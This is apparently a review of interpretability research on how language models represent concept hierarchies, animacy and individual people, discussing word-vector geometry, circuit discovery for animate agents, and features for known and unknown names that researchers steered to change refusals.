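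This is because, after the separate draws, the parent's sample contains only about 70 per cent of the words in the child's sample. In the shuffled case the missing words have nothing in common with the rest, so the child no longer lines up with the parent. Real mammal words resemble other mammal words, including ones missing from the parent's sample. The right angles are therefore not just an accident of high dimension, but they add little to the evidence from the held-out words. The polytopes are even weaker evidence, because almost any four vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. A more demanding prediction is that each category's words cluster at its corner, but Park describes them as slightly dispersed.

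### Trees and circles from word counts

Word statistics offer a simpler explanation of the same geometry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, begin with word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. They measured how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, and found that this falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for close relatives and 0.1 for distant ones. For "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", in that order, this gives

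$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Word2vec in effect finds the patterns across the words that M only stretches (its eigenvectors) and uses the most strongly stretched ones as coordinates. M stretches (1, 1, 1, 1) by 1.6, but this pattern has the same value for every word, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1), is stretched by 1.2 and separates plants from animals. The last two, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), are both stretched by 0.6 and separate flower from tree and bird from fish. The broad division comes before the finer ones, even though the method uses no labels marking birds and fish as animals.

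Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any complete tree with two branches at each fork if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. They drew up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting word and compared the predicted patterns with real word vectors. Vectors from both word2vec and Gemma-2B matched the predictions much better than shuffled labels did. Artificial vectors built only from the fitted decay also reproduced Park and colleagues' result. The difference between the child and parent vectors was nearly but not exactly perpendicular to the parent vector, even without noise.

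The geometry can't be evidence that a model has special machinery for handling hierarchies, since word2vec has none and shows the same pattern. Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful. Their proof covers only word2vec, though, and the match with Gemma is an observation that no theory of how transformers learn yet explains. They also left out words with several meanings, for which context matters most.

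The same arithmetic can also produce curves. Suppose each season has a value of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each of its two neighbours and 0.1 with the season opposite. After the uniform pattern, the strongest patterns for spring, summer, autumn and winter are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both stretched by 0.9. Used as coordinates, they put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which are four points on a circle. Nava and Wyart describe earlier work that derives circles for the months in this way, and maps for cities that differ in latitude and longitude. These shapes can affect what a model does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites experiments on days and months in which models computed with a two-dimensional circular structure that no single direction could replace.

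When the seasons are arranged on a circle, some versions of the linear hypothesis hold and others fail. A probe can pick out summer by checking whether the second coordinate is above 0.5. But the step from spring to summer is (−1, 1) and the step from summer to autumn is (−1, −1), so no single vector leads from each season to the next.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Park and colleagues, and Nava and Wyart, studied the fixed word vectors at the output, so their results don't cover most of the network or any name that takes several tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examines the middle layers of four models from the Llama and Qwen families, using hierarchies of locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. The hierarchy of persons, for example, places Lionel Messi under soccer player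 and soccer player under athlete.

For each level of a hierarchy, they approximated the model's own computation by a linear map from the child's activation s to the parent's activation o in a later layer:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Running the map backwards turns each parent into a vector, and the researchers assigned each child to the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's. They trained and tested on different branches. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. To check whether the model's answer depends on these vectors, they subtracted the old parent's vector from the child's activation at every layer and added the new parent's. They counted the edit as a success if the new parent became a more likely answer than the old one.

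In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 89 per cent of persons and 72 per cent of organisms. Its edits succeeded in 65 per cent of cases for persons and 57 per cent for organisms. Averaging the children's activations did much worse for persons: it found the right parent for 47 per cent, and 10 per cent of the edits succeeded. One edit turned Hank Aaron from a baseball player into a soccer player, but another failed to turn LeBron James into a tennis player.

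Qwen3 14B gave a different result. On examples that all four models had learned, the method found the right parent for 85 per cent of persons, but only 25 per cent of the edits worked. For organisms, the figures were 80 and 12 per cent. Vectors that can be used to read a category from a model may therefore fail to change it, possibly because the model uses the category in a form that isn't linear. The maps worked best with 150 to 250 dimensions, which is a small part of each activation (3,000 to 5,000 numbers) but far more than a single direction. A map trained on one subject could often be used to read hierarchies in another, but edits across subjects mostly failed. What these models use to place a person in a hierarchy is at least partly separate from what they use for an organism or a company.

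### Categories as combinations of attributes

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that each attribute, such as having feathers or laying eggs, has a direction and a threshold in activation space. An item has the attribute if its activation lies beyond the threshold along that direction. A category is the region where all the required attributes hold, so adding an attribute makes the region smaller. If eagles have every attribute of birds and also hunt, the region for eagles lies inside the region for birds. The required attributes explain why a thing belongs to its category, which a hierarchy of word lists leaves out.

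Categories defined this way form a lattice, in which any two have a narrowest category that contains both (the join) and a widest category contained in both (the meet). In a lattice, unlike in a tree, a category can have several parents. Xiong proves that such a lattice exists in a model's activations, but the proof would work for any table of items and yes-or-no attributes, including a nonsensical one. Researchers need to test whether the model's attributes match the real ones.

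Xiong had GPT-4o list attributes for WordNet's animals, plants, foods, events and kinds of cognition, and decide which items had them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted directions recovered the attributes of animals with a score of 82.5 out of 100, which penalizes both missed and false attributions. Random directions scored 45.3 and a method based on averages scored 63.7. Comparing the attributes of two categories to decide whether one includes the other scored 77.1 for animals and 69.6 for cognition. Because GPT-4o produced the labels, these scores partly measure how well the two models agree.

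The operations on categories are less convincing. The join of "dog" and "wolf" correctly included "predator", "animal" and "canine". The meet of "horse" and "zebra" should be empty, since nothing is both, but the method gave "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare". It seems to have returned words closely associated with "horse".

### Which representations count as the same?

Any claim about right angles assumes a way of measuring angles. Yao and colleagues argue that "linear" becomes a definite claim only once we specify which changes to a representation merely change how it is described. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the direction from tools to persons, (4, 3), and the matching probe weights, (0.8, 0.6), point the same way. If we multiply the first number in every activation by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that number by 10, the network computes exactly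 what it did before. But the direction from tools to persons becomes (40, 3), and the probe needs weights (0.08, 0.6) to give the same readings. The two vectors are now 78 degrees apart, although both work as well as before and their dot product is still 5.

A steering vector and the weights of a probe are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Researchers who measure the angle between them, or use one in place of the other, have assumed a particular way of measuring angles. Yao and colleagues show that this choice is arbitrary in parts of a transformer. In standard attention, the model compares one list of numbers, the query, with another, the key. Any reversible linear change to the queries, with a compensating change to the keys, leaves the output the same, so the angles between queries are arbitrary. This change doesn't affect the activations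 passed from layer to layer, so it doesn't rule out measuring angles there.

Park and colleagues acknowledge the same freedom at the output and choose whitening. Another choice could turn their right angles into 60-degree angles without changing any predictions. The choice doesn't affect whether a weighted sum separates persons from tools, or whether four category vectors form a tetrahedron. The pattern of broad and fine divisions also seems fairly secure, since Nava and Wyart reached similar conclusions with and without whitening.

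### Persons and hammers

The accounts give different predictions for "person" as a kind of living being and "hammer" as a kind of tool:

| Account | Person | Hammer | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Living-being vector plus a part at right angles | Tool vector plus a part at right angles | 593 noun categories pooled |
| Nava and Wyart | Splits off from other living beings after the broad division between living beings and things | Splits off from other tools late | Trees of organisms and many other kinds of word |
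| Sakata and colleagues | A linear map leads from the person to the parent category | The same, with different dimensions from those for persons | Kinds of person and kinds of organism, tested separately |
| Xiong | All attributes of living beings, plus others | All attributes of tools, plus others | Animals, plants and foods |
| Curved structures | A position on a scale, if being alive or having a mind is a matter of degree | A position on a scale of usefulness, if there is one | Days, months and places |

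The evidence for "person" is indirect. Park and colleagues must have included it among their 593 categories, since they tested scientists and contestants, and "person" has at least as many words as either. But they report the right angles for all the categories together, not separately for persons within living beings. Sakata and colleagues tested kinds of person, such as athletes and scientists, but their hierarchy starts at "person", so it doesn't connect persons with other organisms. The evidence for "hammer" is weaker. It probably has too few word forms to reach the minimum of 50, and neither Sakata and colleagues nor Xiong included tools.

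The words "person" and "carpenter" would help decide between the accounts. WordNet puts "person" under both "organism" and "causal agent", a category for anything that makes things happen. A lattice can keep both parents, while Nava and Wyart's method must drop one to get a tree. "Carpenter" often occurs near "hammer", although the two are far apart in WordNet. If raw word counts shape the geometry, "carpenter" should lie closer to tools than "judge" does. Nava and Wyart treat such departures from the tree as noise, whereas Park and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect this difference, since neither a carpenter nor a judge is a tool.

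The accounts based on fixed word vectors cannot distinguish a stone used as a hammer from any other stone, because that difference could appear only in the activations a model computes from context.

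## Do language models separate living beings from things?

Whether a noun stands for a living being can depend on context. Peanuts aren't alive, but if a peanut falls in love in a story, readers expect it to sigh or propose. A model trained on English text has only indirect evidence of which nouns stand for living beings. English nouns have no ending that marks them as animate, so the model has to learn from the surrounding verbs and adjectives that boys think and walk and blouses don't.

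A network can learn the ordinary division between living beings and things. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network on artificial sentences and found that its internal representations of animate and inanimate nouns formed separate clusters. It is harder to show that a model can set this division aside when a text requires it.

### A peanut in love

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, tested this distinction in ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, the largest with about 30 billion weights. They began with ordinary animacy, using BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On pairs such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork", the models scored over 80 per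 cent, and some scored higher than people, who got about 87. On pairs such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses", the models scored about 80 per cent and people scored 86. But a model could do this well just by learning which nouns usually go with which verbs.

That shortcut helps less with an unusual character. In 2006 Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum played 60 short stories to Dutch speakers while recording the N400, a brain response that grows when a word's meaning doesn't fit the context. In one version of a story, a nurse talks to a sailor after a boating accident. In another, she talks to an oar, which cries about the storm, complains of a headache and gets some aspirin. The listeners had a strong N400 when the oar first appeared. By its third mention, their response did not differ significantly from their response to the sailor.

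Hanna and colleagues translated the stories into English and used surprisal in place of the N400:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{text so far})$$

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. At the first mention, surprisal was much higher for the objects than for the people. By the third mention, it had fallen to similar levels for both, but all but the largest of the models still showed a significant difference.

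Copying could produce the same drop, because transformers readily repeat words that have already occurred. Another of Nieuwland and van Berkum's experiments avoids this problem. A girl sits next to a diamond who says that he eats erasers and likes to sing, and the story then describes him as either "foolish" or "valuable". People's N400 was far lower for adjectives like "foolish" than for those like "valuable", and so was surprisal in every model. The large models gave adjectives like "foolish" the higher probability in over 90 per cent of the stories. When the models saw only "The diamond was quite", without the story, they favoured adjectives like "valuable" instead.

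The peanut in love also comes from Nieuwland and van Berkum's study. A different peanut appears in English stories that Megan Boudewyn and colleagues published in 2019, where it has a big smile on its face and is amazed to have won two million dollars. People's N400 fell sharply between "smile" and "amazed". The models' surprisal fell only slightly and stayed higher than in the version about a lucky fellow, although the gap between the two versions was smaller in the larger models.

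These results don't establish that the models treated the peanut or the diamond as alive. "Foolish" suits a story about any character who eats erasers. Hanna and colleagues point to a simple model, built by James Michaelov and colleagues, that uses the rest of the context but not the noun.

They therefore cut the context down to one verb, in 10,000 fragments such as "The chair spoke and began to". For each fragment, they compared the model's probabilities for the next word, O, with its probabilities A after a fragment about a person, such as "The woman began to". The measure was

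$$D_{KL}(A \,\|\, O) = \sum_w A(w) \log \frac{A(w)}{O(w)}$$

which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. In all the models, adding the verb moved the predictions towards those for a person. In the OPT models, and narrowly in the LLaMA models, the predictions ended up closer to those for a person than to those for a chair that had not spoken.

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. One model continued "The kilt commented and started to" with "walk", but "The telephone sighed and began to" with "ring". *Language models' processing of animacy*, a poster on the same experiments, reports continuations in which firewood that replied was "helpful" and "happy", while a road that gulped became "narrow". Part of the shift may come from the verb alone, since "spoke and began to" makes "laugh" more likely whatever the subject is. Verbs for mental and social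 acts had a somewhat stronger effect than verbs for physical ones, perhaps because writers often say that objects dance but seldom that they volunteer. The effect also depended on the noun, but neither the noun's rated animacy nor its concreteness explained the differences.

Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on chat models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-4 did better than people on the sentences about subjects and nearly as well on the passive ones. Ranaldi and colleagues couldn't get probabilities from some of these models, so they asked each model to rate its surprise at a story from 0 to 30. The ratings for animated objects began high and fell towards those for people, as the N400 had. This is weaker evidence than surprisal, because a model could base such ratings on general knowledge of what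 people find odd.

Some of Ranaldi and colleagues' examples also show how narrow the tested category can be. They give a woman and a mouse as possible endings for "The glove was noticed by some", and a woman and a horse for "Galileo is concealed by the". In both cases they count the animal as the wrong answer, although mice and horses are alive and can notice or conceal things. Hanna and colleagues likewise concentrated on comparing humans with inanimate objects.

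### The bridge and the flood

These experiments measure only what the models write. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce the behaviour. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which suits a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the", which suits a word like "storm". Only the verb differs, so any difference in the model's predictions must come from the verb.

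To build the pairs, they had GPT 5.4 propose ten groups of words. Each group contained 20 nouns for the thing acted on, 10 verbs that suit a human agent and 10 that suit a force or an event, which makes 20,000 pairs. They dropped pairs that Llama 3.3 70B scored as implausible and pairs whose key words take more than one token in any tested model, which left 9,532.

No single next word is correct, so they scored two large sets of nouns. Set A contains 401 to 450 nouns for persons, depending on the model, and set I a similar number of nouns for artefacts, substances, events and the like. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word. The average logit difference for an unfinished sentence x is

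$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \text{logit}(a \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \text{logit}(i \mid x)$$

With invented scores and only two nouns in each set, the bridge pair might look like this:

| The bridge was … | engineer | farmer | river | storm | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspected by the | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| flooded by the | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 |

A model gets a pair right if m is positive for the first sentence and negative for the second. Guessing each sign at random would get 25 per cent of pairs right. The four models Punzo and colleagues tested got between 45 and 50 per cent right.

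Those figures don't mean that the models confuse persons and things half the time, because a pair can fail even when the verb changes m in the right direction. If m is 3 for "inspected" and 1 for "flooded", for example, the pair counts as a failure. A model that gives nouns for persons slightly higher scores everywhere would fail many pairs this way. Some of the labels are also doubtful. "The program was encrypted by the" and "The appeal was blocked by the" count as calling for a thing, although people encrypt programs and judges block appeals. All four models separated these two sentences from their partners only narrowly.

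### Finding the circuit

Because every part of a transformer only adds to the activations, the contribution of an earlier part u to the input of a later part v forms a connection, or edge, that researchers can alter separately. The most direct test would patch one connection at a time, but Qwen 3 4B has roughly 690,000 of them. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects instead:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_v} L$$

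Here z_u is the output of u in the "inspected" run, z′_u is its output in the "flooded" run, and L is −m, so L rises as the preference for persons falls. The gradient measures how fast L changes with each number in the input to v. Multiplying it by z′_u − z_u estimates how much L would change if u's "flooded" output replaced its "inspected" output in the input to v.

The estimate can fail when an effect levels off. Suppose m rises by 1 for each unit of some contribution until the contribution reaches 1.2, then stays flat. If the contribution is 3 in the "inspected" run and 0 in the "flooded" run, replacing the first value with the second lowers m by 1.2. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Punzo and colleagues used a version called EAP-IG, which averages the gradients at several points between the two runs. At the points 1, 2 and 3, the slopes of m are 1,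 0 and 0, which average ⅓. Multiplying this by the difference of 3 between the runs gives an estimated effect of 1, much closer to the true 1.2.

After ranking the connections, the researchers ran the "flooded" sentence with the highest-ranked contributions copied in from the "inspected" run. They measured how much of the difference this restored, using the same fraction as in the example of the farmer and the trowel:

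$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}{m_{\text{inspected}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}$$

In the invented example, a patched value of 1.55 gives (1.55 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.85. They defined the circuit as the smallest set they tried whose average faithfulness was at least 0.85. They used 500 successful pairs to find each circuit and the rest to evaluate it.

| Model | Pairs right | Connections in circuit | Faithfulness of circuit | After removing the top 20 | After removing the most damaging other 20 |
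|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49.5% | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.9% | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.1% | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The circuit takes up 1.74 per cent of the connections in Qwen and between 7 and 13 per cent in the other models. Qwen's circuit is still nine times the size of GPT-2's, because Qwen has so many more connections. Random sets of connections of the same size restored almost none of the difference. When the researchers repeated the search with other samples of 500 pairs, the circuits overlapped by 80 to 100 per cent.

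### What twenty connections do

The last two columns of the table come from the reverse experiment. The researchers ran the "inspected" sentence through the whole model and replaced the contributions of the 20 highest-ranked connections with their "flooded" values. The preference for persons almost disappeared. They also tried other groups of 20 from the next 180 connections in the ranking, and none reduced the preference by a comparable amount.

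The circuit needs thousands of connections to work, yet it fails when 20 of them are removed. This can happen because information about the verb has to enter the computation somewhere, and one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first layer's MLP. Replacing that connection's contribution makes the model process "inspected" partly as "flooded" from the start, and no later layer can easily recover the difference. Removing these connections might therefore do the same damage in any task that depends on the verb. Testing this on a task that requires the verb but has nothing to do with animacy would show how much of the effect is specific to animacy.

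Other measurements also suggest that the information comes from the verb. The activations for verbs that suit persons and verbs that suit forces already formed two clearly separate groups before the first layer. The MLPs in later layers contributed most directly to the final preference for one set of nouns. Attention seems mainly to move the information to where the model uses it. This is clearest in Llama, where one step moves it from the verb to "by" and another from "by" to "the". The attention patterns hardly differ between the two sentences of a pair, so the difference must lie mostly in the information that attention moves.

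The circuit thus maps a kind of verb to a kind of noun. Neither "engineer" nor "storm" is in the input, so the experiment doesn't test how a model classifies a noun it has read. The peanut stories depend on that ability, because the model reads "peanut" and must infer what sort of character it is.

### New sentences and new names

A circuit for animacy in general should also work on other sentences and nouns. Punzo and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they used 1,000 passive sentences from BLiMP, such as "Amanda was respected by some", with the original sets of nouns. Second, they used their own sentences but replaced the nouns with about 100 personal names and 100 names of places, organisations, products and works. Third, they combined the BLiMP sentences with the names. The table shows how often the preference had the right sign when only the circuit was active, with the full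 model's score in brackets.

| Model | BLiMP sentences, original nouns | Original sentences, names | BLiMP sentences, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits transfer when either the sentences or the nouns change, but fail when both do. The BLiMP results are poor evidence for either half of that conclusion, because all these sentences require a noun for a person. A circuit that always favoured the nouns for persons would score 100 per cent without distinguishing anything, and one that always favoured the other nouns would score 0. GPT-2's circuit scored 95 per cent with one pair of noun sets and 5 per cent with the other, on almost the same sentences.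 A constant bias whose direction depends on the choice of nouns would explain both scores. BLiMP also provides no partner sentence to patch from, so these tests don't yield a new faithfulness value.

The middle column is more informative, since each pair still contains a sentence that calls for a person and one that calls for a thing. The full models score 100 per cent because the researchers kept only the pairs that each model got right, which left just 426 for evaluating Llama. In this column, the original circuits had a faithfulness of 0.91 in Llama and 0.79 in Gemma, but only 0.60 in Qwen and 0.53 in GPT-2. A new search using the names found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.85 in all four models. The old circuit contained 81 per cent of the new circuit's connections in Gemma and 94 per cent in Llama, where the new circuit was much smaller than the old one. But both searches used the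 same verbs, so the shared connections may represent those verbs rather than a general category of persons.

### A fuzzy category or a narrow method?

Punzo and colleagues take their results to confirm that animacy is distributed, context-dependent and "somewhat graded". The circuits support the claim that it is distributed, because they include thousands of connections and their most important MLPs range from the first layer to the late ones.

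The experiment cannot support the claim about gradedness, because it includes no borderline cases. The animate nouns are all words for persons, such as "officer" and "farmer", with no dogs, robots or peanuts among them, and the researchers excluded nouns with any other sense. Human agents and inanimate causes differ in animacy about as sharply as English nouns can. If a circuit found with these nouns fails on personal names, the reason can't be that the names are less clearly animate, since "Maria" refers to a living being as clearly as "farmer" does.

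These failures reflect the method more than the models. With names, the full models still preferred the right kind of word in 84 to 94 per cent of the BLiMP sentences, so the circuits don't capture everything the models use to separate persons from things. The search keeps only the parts needed to restore one average score on one kind of sentence. The researchers also had to cut "the" from the end of each sentence to make room for a name. In Llama, the last step they identified carries information from "by" to "the", so that step can't work without "the". They also scored each name by its first token, which can be ambiguous. "Washington", for example, can be a person or a city.

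The result is narrower still because the circuits come only from pairs in which a model gets the preference right, about half of the total. The experiment would not show whether a model uses other parts for harder sentences, or whether the same parts give the wrong answer there. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to successes and to nouns for persons, and they describe their circuits as relative to the task, which fits their evidence better than a fuzzy category does.

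Sentences about animals would test this directly. After "The bone was buried by the", a model should favour "dog" over "storm". If the same 20 connections were necessary for that prediction, that would be some evidence that the circuit represents living agents. If removing them affected only the predictions for persons, "human agent" would be a better name for the category. Nouns for plants would help distinguish being alive from being an agent, since an oak is alive but can't perform actions such as inspecting a bridge.

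### Attention heads and word order

English speakers also tend to mention living beings first, even if that requires a passive, so "The boy was hit by the ball" sounds natural although "The ball hit the boy" is shorter. Li, Cong and Francis (2026) studied how animacy influences the choice between active and passive in GPT-2 Small and, according to Punzo and colleagues, identified attention heads that mediate the effect. (A head is one of several units in a layer that carry out attention in parallel.) Ryu's *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined how GPT-2's heads contribute to its sensitivity to plausible combinations of nouns and verbs.

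In the bridge sentences, by contrast, attention heads were much less important than MLPs. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. When choosing word order, the model has already read a noun whose animacy must influence later words, whereas in the bridge sentences it has read a verb and must predict a noun. Both tasks require attention to move information between positions. Because both studies used GPT-2 Small, researchers could remove the heads that Li, Cong and Francis identified and check whether the model still prefers "engineer" after "inspected by the". If it does, GPT-2 handles animacy at least partly through separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

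## How do models represent individual people?

A name like "Michael Jordan" usually refers to one man, while words like "engineer" and "farmer" refer to kinds of people. To answer a question about Jordan, a model may have to recognise his name and recall facts from its training data. If a story introduces an unknown character called Alice, the model has no facts about her to recall and must instead keep track of the details the story gives. A model can have one of these three abilities without the others.

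### Units and features for famous people

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and found single units that each responded to one public figure or fictional character. The unit for Spider-Man responded to photographs of the costume, drawings from the comics and the written word "spider". This is close to a local code. But the unit for Donald Trump also responded, less strongly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

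In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features to search for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They report features for famous people, among others. Many of the features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

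A label may fit the texts that activate a feature most strongly but not those that activate it weakly. Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well about 1,000 texts fitted the label for a Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nearly all the texts with the highest activations mentioned the bridge, but texts about other bridges and monuments also appeared at lower activations. One critic pointed out that, by these ratings, the typical text that activated the feature had nothing to do with the bridge. Similarly, a feature for a famous physicist could be strongly active on her name and weakly active on many kinds of text about laboratories and prizes. Later layers may well use that weak activity, so calling the feature hers would describe only part of what it does.

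### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a more general distinction between names that a model has facts about and names that it doesn't. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the public database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Some of the labels must be wrong, since a model can guess the genre of a film it has no facts about, but the two groups should still differ clearly.

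They then ran the activation at the last token of each name through sparse autoencoders for every layer. For each feature, they calculated a separation score,

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where each f is the fraction of names in that group on which the feature is active. (For features that detect unknown names, the subtraction goes the other way.) A feature that is active for 95 per cent of known players and 5 per cent of unknown ones scores 0.90 for players. But the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. If this feature scores only 0.10 for songs, it ranks below one that scores 0.60 for everything.

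The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top feature for known names was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top feature for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active for 53 per cent of these in Gemma 2 2B and 76 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-name feature was active for 6 and 13 per cent. The features are informative but far from perfect, although some of the new songs may share a title with an older one.

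Familiar names are also easier to predict from their first few letters or words, so the features might track predictability instead. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues correlated each feature's activity with the probability the model had given to the current token, over a large sample of web text. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.07 for the known-name feature and 0 for the unknown-name feature, which they take as evidence against this explanation. But a feature active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens would probably show a weak correlation over all tokens even if it did track predictability. If it were simply on or off, and the tokens that switched it on were one standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.08. Comparing known and unknown names that are equally predictable would be a better test.

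### Steering towards refusal and invention

Although the autoencoders were trained on the base model, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat model, which Google had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the direction for unknown names made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, for all four types of entity. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

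The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves, so they may have pushed the model well outside its normal range. In one example, the output varied widely with the steering strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B generated the answer that Leo Barnhorst, a player it had no facts about, was born in Berlin. At strengths from 200 to 400, the output was that it had no information. At 500, the output described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it was an instruction to associate him with baseball. The researchers chose strengths between 400 and 550.

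A removal experiment avoids this problem. The researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals became much rarer. This suggests that the chat model relies on the direction when it declines to answer. Llama 3.1 8B showed similar results when the researchers added or removed the unknown-name direction, but adding the known-name direction did not reduce its refusals.

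These directions seem to work partly through attention. In Gemma, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the position where the model answers. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of the later heads promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, while another promoted "NBA" and "basketball". The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown names, and steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name. The evidence is weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

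### A familiar name without the facts

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how features influence one another on individual prompts. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model generated an apology for having no record of him. The features behind this apology are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default activity, and features for familiar names suppress it, so the model can answer "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport, such as chess, apparently at random.

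Some of their predictions failed. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, so the mechanism they found is probably only part of what produces a refusal.

One mistake shows that a model can recognise a person without having the relevant facts. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several familiar-name features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. It seems the name was familiar enough to prevent a refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

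*HalluSAE* (2026) starts from false answers and looks for features that accompany them. Two of the features it finds correlate with answers that replace one entity with another, and two others correlate with wrong numbers. These correlations don't confirm that the features for known and unknown names have the same effects in newer models.

### Changing one fact about a person

If a model stores facts about a person separately, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this on five types of entity, including 928 Nobel laureates. Each laureate has five attributes: field, year of the award, year of birth, country of birth and gender.

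Ernest Rutherford, for example, was born in New Zealand and won the prize for chemistry, while Gabriela Mistral was born in Chile and won the prize for literature. As in the edit that moved Paris to Japan, a researcher copies only the part of the activation that is supposed to encode Mistral's field into a prompt about Rutherford. The model should now give literature as his field but still place his birth in New Zealand in 1871. Huang and colleagues call the share of patches that change the intended attribute Cause, and the share that leave the other attributes unchanged Iso. The final score is their average:

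$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

A method can score about 50 per cent by changing nothing, because its Cause would be 0 and its Iso about 100. Replacing everything about Rutherford with everything about Mistral would also score about 50 if it worked perfectly, because Cause would be near 100 and Iso near 0. In Llama 2 7B, replacing the whole activation scored 40.5 on held-out entities, averaged over all five types. Sparse autoencoders scored 48.6, so on this measure they did no better than leaving the model alone. One likely reason is that an autoencoder rebuilds the rest of the activation imperfectly.

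The best method scored 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new prompts. It finds a set of directions by testing patches and adjusting the directions until a patch changes the chosen attribute and as little else as possible. It could score highly using about 4 per cent of the dimensions, or some 160 directions. This is far more than one direction, as with the hierarchies of people.

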